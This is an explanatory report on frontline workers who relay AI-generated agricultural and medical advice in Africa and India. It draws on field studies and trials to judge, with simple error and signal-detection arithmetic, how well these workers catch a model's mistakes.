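# Frontline workers as the check on AI advice that reaches people secondhand

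## How AI advice reaches people through a frontline worker

Advice from an AI model often reaches people secondhand, through a frontline worker who asks the model a question and then tells someone else what to do. The worker may be an agricultural adviser, a community health worker, a clinical officer or a volunteer at an advice centre. The farmer, patient or client who gets the advice, here called the recipient, bears its consequences and may never see the model's words. Governments and charities have set up many such arrangements where smartphones and specialists are scarce. The people who run them often describe the worker as the safeguard against the model's mistakes.

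### A goat in Ndodo

Christina Matsenga farms in Ndodo, a village in Malawi's Lilongwe district, and has no smartphone. When her goat stopped eating, as the journalist Alessio Perrone recounted in *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter* (2024), she went to Anna Chimalizeni, a farmer support agent. Chimalizeni photographed the goat and sent the pictures over WhatsApp to Ulangizi, a chatbot whose name means "advisor" in Chichewa, the local language. Within seconds the chatbot replied in Chichewa with treatment recommendations, which Chimalizeni read aloud. Matsenga would normally have had to travel 25 miles to the capital to see a government officer.

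According to Microsoft's *An advisor in their pocket*, software turns a voice message into text, a second program translates it into English, and a large language model composes an answer from material that the Malawian Ministry of Agriculture supplied. The ministry's manual is 700 pages long and exists only in English. Chimalizeni told Bloomberg, in a story that TechCentral carried in June 2024, that most people in her area cannot read or write, so she types their problems and reads the response to them. They can also listen to it as a voice note. Ndodo had one smartphone for 150 villagers.

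The exchange can be slower. Gregory Gondwe, reporting for the Associated Press in September 2025, described the work of Patrick Napanja, a support agent in the southern district of Mulanje. Agents like him generally have 150 to 200 farmers each and try to visit them in village groups once a week. The connection is so poor that waiting for replies sometimes takes up most of an hour-long meeting, and agents sometimes climb a nearby hill to find a signal. Waiting leaves less time for farmers to ask what an answer means and for the agent to think about whether it is right.

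Opportunity International, a Chicago charity that provides small loans and training, runs Ulangizi. Developers from AIS, a technology firm in Virginia, donated their work on the first version, and the AI company Gooey.ai supplied a platform for it. The Malawian government has put money into the tool, and a ministry official told Gondwe that its answers follow official farming advice. The agents are lead farmers, experienced local farmers whom the charity trains to teach their neighbours. Opportunity International's *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a pilot with about 150 agents and government officers between February and April 2024. They sent about 4,000 queries, of which the chatbot answered 84%, and 95% of users considered the answers accurate.

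That last figure measures users' opinions, and government officers, who have more expertise, rated the chatbot's accuracy lower than the support agents did. Napanja told Gondwe, "I used to struggle to provide answers to some farming challenges," and said that he now uses the app. A worker in that position consults the model when his own knowledge is insufficient, which is also when he is least able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

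### Four arrangements

Ulangizi's agents read out what the model writes. In other programmes, the worker is involved at a different point in the process. What recipients can see and whom they can question depend largely on what the worker sees and when.

| Arrangement | What the worker sees, and when | What the recipient can see | Whom the recipient can question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading out | The finished answer, while passing it on | The worker, the phone and often the answer itself | The worker at once, and the model through the worker |
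| Draft approval | A draft, before any advice goes out | The final message, without the draft or the edits | The approving worker, if the recipient can reach them |
| Second opinion | The model's comments, after making a plan | Usually only the worker's final plan | The worker, who can explain the original reasoning |
| Private consultation | Any answer the worker asked for, at any time | Only the worker | The worker, but not about a model the recipient does not know of |

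A worker reading the advice aloud has little chance to check it, because the check has to happen mid-sentence and often in front of a group. The advantage over other ways of passing on advice is that a farmer who hears the voice note knows what the model's answer was. The worker cannot leave out half of it unnoticed, and the farmer, who knows her goat best, can object immediately.

Approving a draft before it is sent gives the worker time to check the advice and privacy to correct it without embarrassment. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Ghana that sends draft pest advice to an extension officer in the farmer's area before the farmer gets it. But the officer starts from a draft that already looks complete, and may be judging a field they have not visited.

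When the model gives a second opinion, the worker commits to a plan before the model comments on it. Researchers have tried this in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria. Because there is a record of what the worker would have done alone, they can measure whether the model's comments made the plan better or worse. The patient still deals with a clinician and may not notice any difference.

Private consultation leaves no such record. A caseworker who types a client's problem into a general chatbot on her own phone creates no log that her employer can read, and her client has no reason to ask about one. Workers do not always want to hide the model. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which community health workers valued AI output because it lent legitimacy to what they told patients. The same tool can also be used in more than one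 arrangement. If a support agent looks up the next day's likely questions on Ulangizi and then answers them from memory, the farmers are hearing the result of a private consultation.

### How this differs from using a chatbot, and from reviewing one

A farmer who uses a chatbot herself does everything that she and a frontline worker would otherwise divide between them. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot for farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra that takes spoken or written questions in local dialects and shows where its answers come from. The farmer words the question herself, gets the whole answer and can ask again if something does not fit. She has no worker to stop a bad answer, but she also avoids the risk that a worker will shorten a good one. When a worker passes on the advice, the worker can check the source, but it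 is the farmer who could lose the crop.

The worker also differs from the usual "human in the loop", a person who reviews a system's output or can overrule it. At Digital Green, a nonprofit that runs a farming chatbot called FarmerChat, for example, local agronomists and vets regularly check the answers farmers have received and feed corrections back into the models, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. Such reviewers probably know more about crop disease than a village agent does, but they judge the text of an answer, often after the farmer has acted on it. The agent can look at the plant, may know what the family can afford, and will be back next week. Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, in *Grounding AI in practice*, count farmers' ability to ask follow-up questions or raise concerns among the strengths of in-person advice.

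### How common it is in 2026

Published figures give only a rough idea of how many people this advice reaches, because the organisations behind the tools count users, not the people those users advise. Microsoft, which supplies the cloud service behind Ulangizi, says that hundreds of trained agents in Malawi support 100,000 households. Opportunity International planned to take the tool to Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda and Ghana. The Kenyan version exists, and *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) includes it among five farming tools from a programme that the Gates Foundation funded in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In health care, *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reports that diagnostic tools and chatbots for community health workers are at various stages of development and use across the Global South.

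FarmerChat is the largest case with a clear link to frontline workers. Digital Green introduced it in 2023 through more than 5,000 government extension agents in five Indian states, according to Sharma's *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers*. By February 2026 it had over a million users in five countries, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026). Rural Voice also gives a total of a million, for India, but it counts farmers and extension workers together, and neither source gives separate figures. The World Bank also combines farmers and frontline staff in its figure of three million MahaVISTAAR downloads in a few months.

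Direct use is cheaper than advice given in person. Digital Green estimates that advice costs up to 3,300 rupees per farmer per year in person and 33 through FarmerChat. But direct users are not typical farmers. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a telephone survey of 450 users in Kenya, found that 51% had a university, polytechnic or higher education. Farmers without a smartphone or much schooling still depend on someone else to ask for them.

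The person who passes on the advice is often not a frontline worker. In the same survey, 79% of users had shared the chatbot's advice with others in the previous 30 days, and about a third of those had shared it with more than ten people. The secondhand audience may therefore be larger than any network of agents could reach, and much of it gets its advice from neighbours who have no training in the role and no duty to get it right.

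### Two older bodies of research

Researchers studied advice passed on through intermediaries long before chatbots existed. Much of their work concerns agricultural extension, the services that bring research findings to farmers through advisers, visits and training. More than 100 countries have these services, according to Pethe's *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (2026), and the United States founded its national system in 1914. Poorer countries have few advisers, who are also called extension agents. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers in most countries, and estimates for Kenya range from one per 1,000 to one per 5,000. Public agents in India reach about a tenth of farm households, and Pethe cites research in which large farmers were 22 times more likely than the smallest to hear from one. Davis and colleagues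 add other long-standing faults: generic advice, conflicting messages from rival providers, recommendations made to sell products, and the neglect of women. A chatbot may improve the agent's advice, but it does not change which farmers the agent visits. A large part of this literature consists of experiments with lead farmers, which have tested which kinds of messenger get neighbours to change what they do.

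The second body of research began with a study of the 1940 US presidential election by Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues. Voters mentioned conversations with people they knew more often than they mentioned the media, although Lazarsfeld's team had expected radio and newspapers to persuade people directly. The researchers proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders (people whose views others around them tend to follow) and from those leaders to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tested the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955) by interviewing some 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They found opinion leaders at every social level, and women who led opinion on fashion did not necessarily lead it on politics. Later studies showed that most people hear big news directly from the media, so the theory describes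 the spread of influence better than the spread of information.

Two differences limit what the theory can predict about AI. Katz and Lazarsfeld's leaders earned their following, whereas an employer appoints an extension agent. Newspapers also printed the same words for everybody, so a listener who doubted a leader's account could look up the article. A chatbot's answer exists in one conversation on one phone, so a recipient who doubts the worker's version has no other copy to check.

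### The path of an error

A bad answer passes through several stages before it can kill a goat or ruin a crop. The first is the question. Somebody must describe or photograph the sick animal or spotted leaf, and a mistake here can carry through to the advice. Collis and colleagues give an example from India, where speech software mistook a Hindi speaker's word for mushroom for a similar-sounding one, the translation program rendered that as "mosquitoes", and the chatbot answered the wrong query. A good worker can prevent other mistakes at this stage. In March 2025, some 30 field officers from seven countries told Davis and her colleagues how they question, listen and revise their guesses until they understand the farmer's problem.

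The worker then checks the answer and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Advice about mosquitoes will puzzle any mushroom grower, but an agent who does not know the right dose of a veterinary drug cannot tell when the answer gives a wrong one. Next, the worker relays the advice in whole, in part or in altered form, and the recipient decides whether to follow it. If the advice fails, the recipient has to tell the worker, and the worker has to tell the people who run the model. Without this return channel, the same mistake can reach the next village.

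A little arithmetic shows how the stages combine. Let E be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, C the worker's catch rate (the share of wrong answers that the worker rejects or corrects), R the share of the remaining wrong answers that the worker passes on with the error intact, and A the share of those that recipients act on. The share of all answers that end as a harmful action is then

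E × (1 − C) × R × A.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 100 AI answers are wrong. If the worker catches three of these and forgets to mention another, and recipients act on half of the remaining six, then three in 100 answers do harm. The true figure could be higher because the formula leaves out mistakes that the worker adds to correct advice.

It also shows why a low rate of harm is weak evidence of how well the worker checks advice. In the user survey that Collis and colleagues report, half of the farmers who had not applied the chatbot's advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. Such shortages lower A by preventing farmers from applying advice, whether good or bad. An observer who counted only the harm might mistakenly attribute the low rate to the worker's vigilance.

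### The claim that the worker is the oversight

Richard Chongo, who directs Opportunity International's work in Malawi, calls Napanja the "human in the loop". Li and colleagues likewise write that fully automated advice bypasses oversight by local agronomists and extension officers, which they consider critical for preventing systemic failures. In its strongest form, the claim is that the frontline worker is the real oversight of the model and keeps its errors from doing harm, whatever tests its developers ran. The claim has merit because the worker has local knowledge that never enters the chat, can look at the animal or the patient, and has to face the same people again if the advice turns out badly.

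These tools warrant caution because their designers included frontline workers mainly to reach more people. Collis and colleagues recommend extension agents and community health workers as a channel because a programme can more reliably equip them with smartphones. Opportunity International built Ulangizi because farmers kept asking its agents questions that the agents could not answer. Previously, an agent would consult a government extension officer about such questions, which took time and sometimes required travel. The chatbot makes that trip unnecessary, but it also removes the officer, who was best qualified to notice a mistake.

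There is also evidence that some frontline workers defer to AI. *We Are Tired of Explaining* cites research from before large language models with ASHAs, India's village health workers. The ASHAs knew little about AI, were fairly open to it, and often treated its output as infallible.

To be an effective check on AI advice, frontline workers would have to stop a good share of the wrong answers without rejecting many right ones. They would also have to pass on doses and warnings accurately, keep the recipient's trust when they overrule the AI, and report bad outcomes, such as the death of a goat. The Ulangizi pilot offers little evidence on any of this. It recorded how many queries got an answer and what users thought of the replies. Opportunity International left for later research how experts would rate the answers and how farmers were applying and benefiting from them.

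## Whether workers catch the model's errors

The best evidence on whether frontline workers catch a model's errors comes from clinics in Kenya and Nigeria, where researchers recorded what health workers did with the model's advice and doctors judged the results. The workers ignored a great deal of both bad and good advice, and in the trial that allows the closest comparison they could barely tell the two apart.

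### When a check does more good than harm

A worker who rejects everything the model suggests will catch every error but get no use out of the model. Judging how well a worker checks the advice therefore requires both the share of errors the worker catches (the catch rate, c) and the share of good advice the worker rejects (the wrongful rejection rate, r).

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on how radar operators pick out faint signals, combines the two into one measure of discrimination:

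d′ = z(c) − z(r).

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A worker who rejects 84% of wrong advice and 16% of good advice has a d′ of about 2. One who rejects 60% of both has a d′ of zero, because their rejections don't distinguish wrong advice from good. A suspicious worker and a trusting one can have the same d′, since it measures how well they tell good advice from bad, not how readily they reject advice in general.

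Whether the check is worth having also depends on how often the model is wrong and on what is at stake. Let p be the model's error rate, h the harm averted when the worker stops a wrong answer, and b the benefit lost when the worker rejects a good one. Checking then helps only if

p·c·h > (1 − p)·r·b.

The left side is the average harm prevented per piece of advice, and the right side is the average benefit lost. Suppose that 8% of the advice is wrong (p = 0.08), the worker catches 40% of the errors (c = 0.4) and wrongly rejects 23% of the good advice (r = 0.23), and a good answer does a fifth as much good as a bad one does harm (b = 0.2, h = 1). The check then prevents 0.032 units of harm and loses 0.042 units of benefit, so recipients would do better if the worker passed on all the advice unread.

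Good advice is much more common than bad in this example, so small losses on it add up. Rearranging the condition shows that the worker must be selective enough for c/r to exceed (b/h) × (1 − p)/p, which is 2.3 here, but her ratio is only 1.7.

The formula compares a worker who checks the model's answers with one who passes them all on, so it doesn't show whether the model is worth using at all. It also counts every rejected wrong answer as a good outcome, but a worker who spots a wrong dose may replace it with another wrong dose. Finally, h is an average, so a worker who misses many small mistakes but stops the one fatal overdose can still be worth having.

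### A second opinion in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring these quantities with real patients. The study took place in two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 participants were community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma and are often the only staff a patient sees in a rural public clinic.

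Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who took a history and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The worker sent this note to a language model, received its comments and wrote a second plan. A physician at the same clinic then assessed the patient afresh and provided the actual care, using neither plan. Later the physician compared the two plans without being told which one the worker had written after receiving the model's comments. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom the physician had not thought to test.

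This design has two advantages over a review of written records. The judge had examined the patient and so knew things the worker had missed or left out, and the laboratory results did not depend on anybody's opinion. A software fault kept the order of the plans from being random for the first few weeks, so the researchers used physicians' ratings only for the 491 visits after they fixed it.

In response to the model's comments, the workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%, and nearly all of them liked the tool. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share after the model's comments was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference well within the range of chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share with missing care instructions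 fell by 2.2 points from 41%. The share with a wrong or missing diagnosis did not change, and the number of tests that physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

The laboratory results were mixed too. The workers dropped about 30 malaria tests, nearly all for patients without malaria, which saved money in a dry season when the disease was rare. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and each group of extra tests found one case. The model's comments led workers to test the wrong patients for anaemia, since the extra tests found it in 4% of patients, while testing everyone with relevant symptoms or demographics found it in 11%.

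One of the dropped malaria tests was for a patient who did have the disease. The model's advice was to confirm a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan. A catch rate does not count errors that workers introduce into correct advice.

### How well the workers filtered

Abaluck and colleagues split the model's comments into separate recommendations, about 3.8 per patient, to find out why so many changes did so little good. They classed each recommendation by whether following it would move the worker's plan closer to the physician's or further away. On average, 1.98 recommendations per patient would move the plan closer, 1.32 would move it further away, and the rest were unclear.

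The workers followed 0.739 of the 1.98 helpful recommendations (37%) and 0.444 of the 1.32 unhelpful ones (34%), which gives a d′ of about 0.1. They turned down 66% of the bad advice, but that catch rate overstates how well they spotted errors, because they also turned down 63% of the good advice.

The same counts, split by type of recommendation, show that the workers were not equally poor at everything.

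| Type of recommendation | Share followed when it pointed towards the physician's plan | Share followed when it pointed away | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 37% | 34% | 0.1 |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | 0.4 |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | 0.1 |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% | 0.8 |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% | Under 0.1 |

The workers did best on advice to the patient, such as drinking more fluids or when to return, which is close to what their training covers. On laboratory tests they were nearly guessing. The overall figure also somewhat understates their ability to tell good advice from bad. Most suggestions about history and examination were good, but the workers rarely acted on them, perhaps because it meant going back to a patient they had already questioned. When those suggestions are excluded, the workers followed 45% of the helpful recommendations and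 36% of the unhelpful ones, which raises d′ to about 0.2 but still makes them a weak filter.

Two features of the method make these figures less reliable. Another language model, GPT-5, sorted the recommendations and labelled which ones the worker had followed, and any mistakes in sorting would tend to make a real difference look smaller. The physician's plan, which served as the benchmark, can also be wrong. Of the 49 patients whose blood tests showed anaemia, the physicians had ordered a test for four, the same number as the health workers had before seeing the model's comments. Some recommendations that count as unhelpful may therefore have been right.

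The conditions were also unusual. The researchers had trained the workers to treat the comments as possibly wrong and to adopt only those they agreed with, which should have sharpened their judgement. But the workers knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, so they had less reason to think hard. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a register of economists' experiments, lists the model as the September 2024 version of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, call it "GPT4", but the registry gives the exact version and is probably right. A better model would have made fewer bad recommendations, but the workers would not necessarily have been better at spotting those that remained.

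### What the worker leaves out

Some of the model's bad recommendations resulted from omissions in the worker's note. If a worker does not ask about a symptom, or asks but does not write it down, the model receives an incomplete description of the patient.

Abaluck and colleagues tested this by writing a composite note for every patient and running the same prompt again. The note kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan but replaced the worker's description of the patient, including symptoms and examination findings, with the physician's. With the fuller description, helpful recommendations about laboratory tests rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and unhelpful ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Recommendations about prescriptions hardly changed. Even with the physician's observations, the model made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

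So poor notes explain part of the problem, mainly for tests. This part is especially hard for a worker to catch because the model's answer fits the note, the note fits what the worker believes about the patient, and nothing in the reply draws attention to the question the worker never asked.

Lay people lose far more accuracy at this step. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical cases and asked them what was wrong and where they should seek care. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever sources they liked. Given the full text of the cases, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. Many had typed in only some of the symptoms,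 and others did not use the model's correct suggestion.

A trained health worker should ask better questions than the people in Bean's study, and the composite notes suggest a smaller loss. But the comparison is a reason not to judge an arrangement by the model's score on complete written cases, in which somebody has already asked the patient everything that matters. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, which is typical of research that uses such cases, cites a Rwandan study in which leading models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

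### Three studies of AI Consult

Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has the longest published record of using a language model in this way. Its tool, AI Consult, comments on the notes of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe on their own. All three main studies of the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

In the first version of the system, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted the model's comments. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. For each visit, the doctors could see the clinician's original notes, the model's reply and the final notes. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies (7.8%) and rated 37 of these as major concerns. The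 most common problem was an unsuitable medicine.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 reached the final notes, 25 in full and 42 in part. The clinicians left out the other 48, a catch rate of 42%. The doctors had found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, and the clinicians removed some or all of the risk from only 118 of them (22%) in response to the model's comments. In 362 cases, the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

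On these figures the clinicians were more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice, but that isn't enough to conclude that they were worse than chance at telling the two apart. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that most were omissions, in which the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can follow such advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice takes work. One reviewer had also contributed 10 of the 37 major cases. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the advice.

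The omissions still show a weakness of second opinions. A clinician who has made a mistake will have trouble noticing that the model has missed it too, and may become more confident.

The error rate depends heavily on who is judging. Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 replies from the same version of the tool and found none that were unsafe. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 replies would be about three in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at different cases. Anyone who puts a value of p into the formula above is relying on one such standard.

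*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the internal audit and a redesigned tool. It runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal as the clinician fills in each part of the record. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The researchers, who work for Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

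This is the most favourable result of the three, for two main reasons. The doctors judged care from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Penda also campaigned to get its clinicians to use the tool, and the effect grew after the campaign began. Patients' own reports were consistent with the later trial. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance.

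The Nigerian trial gives a direct reason to be wary of judgements made from notes. Academic doctors there reviewed the written plans of 59 selected patients and found that the share with errors was 16 percentage points lower after the model's comments. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a fall of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academics may have better understood the long-term risk, or the physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and would not take the tablets.

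### The Kenyan randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the redesigned tool in a randomised trial, published as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for the same complaint, the need for emergency care, missed diagnoses, wrong prescriptions and deaths.

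Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the raw difference, probably because the two groups drew patients from different mixes of clinics. The Kawangware clinic, for example, supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could lead readers to think that fewer patients in the AI group got worse.

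The trial was too small to settle whether the tool reduces treatment failures. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The results make a large benefit or a large harm unlikely, because the estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The notes improved, as they had in the earlier study. A panel of six family doctors was more likely to rate the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record highly when the clinician had the tool.

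The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, in which the model had raised a serious concern. The doctors rated 92% of this advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, followed it partly in 57.3%, and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 72% of cases.

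Since the panel rated only 82 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as neutral or worse, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that it thought safe. The clinicians therefore usually erred by making too little use of good advice. For these alerts p was small and r was large, and a human check does the most harm under those conditions. The clinicians may have had reasons that the notes did not record, such as a patient who could not pay for a test, but such reasons would have to be very common to explain most of the 634.

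The panel's review of red alerts could not identify problems that the model missed. If the model showed a green signal beside a dangerous prescription, the clinician had no advice to reject and the panel had no alert to review.

### Why workers accept bad advice

The usual explanation for failed checks is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The ASHAs, village health workers in India, are a clear example because they often treated AI output as infallible.

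Wadhwa et al. showed mock-ups of chatbot conversations to 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan and asked whether they would follow the advice. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. On routine questions clearly answered in the official training material, such as when to give a newborn the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, the ASHAs accepted 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. They therefore caught about 41% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 15% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. They did about equally well on harder questions, such as what to do when a family refuses a hospital birth.

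That is much better than the Nigerian result, but the ASHAs had easier tasks. They were judging single answers to questions from their own curriculum, and there were many wrong answers to notice. They still accepted more than half of the errors.

The tone of the answer made a large difference. One mock chatbot was written in the voice of a friend and passed on what a named ASHA nearby had done. Participants liked it best and accepted 90% of its wrong answers to routine questions. Another was written in the voice of the state health department. Participants liked it least and accepted 9% of its wrong answers, while following 90% of its correct ones. One participant said the official style made her slow down and compare the answer with what she knew, whereas another said of the friendly version, "It was just a quick yes." These percentages come from small numbers of answers (the 9% is one out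 of 11), so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still a problem for designers, because users may be least likely to check the version they like best.

### Why they reject good advice

Automation bias does not explain why workers at the clinics in Kano and Nairobi ignored most of the model's help. One difference is that the ASHAs saw a finished answer to a question and had no plan of their own to defend, while the clinicians had already made up their minds when the model's comments arrived. For the clinicians, each change meant admitting a mistake and doing more work. Nobody has compared the two arrangements with the same workers, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, giving the model's advice as a second opinion may make workers less likely to accept its mistakes but more likely to ignore its good advice.

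Timing adds to the difficulty. When Penda tested versions of the tool that commented as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians had often already explained the next steps to the patient and were uncomfortable taking them back, so the final design comments earlier. In early tests, the model also raised red alerts over every gap in a patient's history, and Penda loosened the threshold so that clinicians would not start to ignore the alerts.

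Clinicians have little time to check the model's advice. The median consultation in the randomised trial lasted 11 minutes. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She finds about half of the model's recommendations helpful and few of them wrong. A clinician with that experience has learned that most comments can wait, which is sensible on average but could harm a patient when a comment is important.

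### Facts that only the worker has

Workers are best at catching errors the model makes because it lacks information about the place or the patient. The doctors who reviewed Penda's records found several mistakes that a local clinician would probably notice. The model treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also suggested tests that the clinics could not do and medicines that were not on local lists. Agweyu and colleagues describe one case in which a clinician overruled an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

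Local knowledge can also make good advice more useful. Njeri was treating a four-month-old boy for what looked like a cold when a yellow alert flagged his fast pulse, which she had passed over in the notes, and recommended checking his heart. The model could not examine the child, but Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

These cases suggest that frontline workers can often judge whether advice fits the patient, the season and the available supplies, but are less able to judge whether a dose or a differential diagnosis is right. The Nigerian figures fit this pattern, as workers were better at telling good suggestions from bad on advice to patients than on laboratory tests.

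The mistakes that workers notice most easily also make them distrust the model in general. Penda's clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when it recommended things that made no sense locally, and Agweyu and colleagues think this is one reason so much good advice went unused. Giving the model the clinic's drug list and the local altitude would remove these errors and might win back some trust, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be ones that workers are not good at catching.

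### What happens as models improve

The models in the Kenyan and Nigerian studies date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, which reduces harm but also makes the worker's check less useful. On routine questions, the ASHAs caught 41% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected 15% of good ones. If, as assumed earlier, a good answer does a fifth as much good as a bad one does harm, their checking does slightly more good than harm when 8% of answers are wrong. It prevents 0.033 units of harm per answer and loses 0.028 units of benefit. Once the error rate falls below about 7%, the same checking does net harm.

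However, people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In experiments reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people searching images for a target missed a larger share of targets when targets were scarce. In one experiment, they missed more than half when only 10% of the images contained one. Combining several people's judgements reduced misses under most conditions but not this one, because a majority vote increases misses when each person is more likely to miss a target than spot it. A second worker checking the same advice might therefore add little. Labelling images is very different from treating patients, though, and nobody has yet tested this effect on frontline workers who relay AI advice.

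*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who supervise AI systems. It cites Bastani and Cachon, who calculated that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. It adds that a higher volume of decisions can cancel out gains in accuracy. If a tool halves the error rate but triples the number of decisions, total errors rise by half. A chatbot that lets one agent answer three times as many farmers could have the same effect.

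Some of this is a reasonable response to rare errors rather than carelessness. In the image experiments, people also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, and someone who knows that nearly all answers are right should need more persuading to reject one. In the standard signal detection model, a worker's doubts about good and bad answers follow two overlapping bell curves, and she rejects any answer that raises more than a certain amount of doubt. Suppose she has the ASHAs' d′ of 0.8 and sets that threshold perfectly, given the same values of h and b. When 8% of answers are wrong, she should reject only the most doubtful ones and will catch 26% of the errors. When 2% are wrong, she should accept almost everything and will catch fewer than 1%.

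At that point the worker is no longer a check in practice, although she is making the best choice given the odds. Motivation and warnings cannot fix this, because they mostly change how readily she rejects advice, not how well she can tell good advice from bad. To tell them apart better, she needs new information, such as a dosing chart to compare with the answer or a second look at the patient.

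Workers should reject more advice when following bad advice would do much more harm than rejecting good advice. If it would do fifty times as much harm, the same worker facing the same 2% error rate should reject enough advice to catch about two-thirds of the errors. Drug doses are often like this, because a worker who doubts one may need only a minute to look it up. A programme with an accurate model will therefore get more protection from workers who look up every dose than from workers who are slightly wary of every answer.

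## Approving the model's drafts before delivery

Draft approval gives a worker time to look up a dose before the recipient hears it. But an officer who approves a draft without thinking sends the model's plan, whereas a clinician who ignores a second opinion keeps her own. Approvers will therefore probably use more of the model's good advice than the clinicians in Kano and Nairobi did, but also let more of its errors through.

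### From a farmer's report to an approved answer

Pezego-HITL, the pest-advice system for Ghana, uses this arrangement. In one of Li and colleagues' sample cases, maize in Ejura, in the Ashanti region, has three fall armyworm larvae on each plant. The farmer photographs the damage in a phone app and assigns the report to an extension officer. Image recognition identifies the pest, and the system adds the crop's growth stage and the weather forecast, which in this case is rain within 24 hours.

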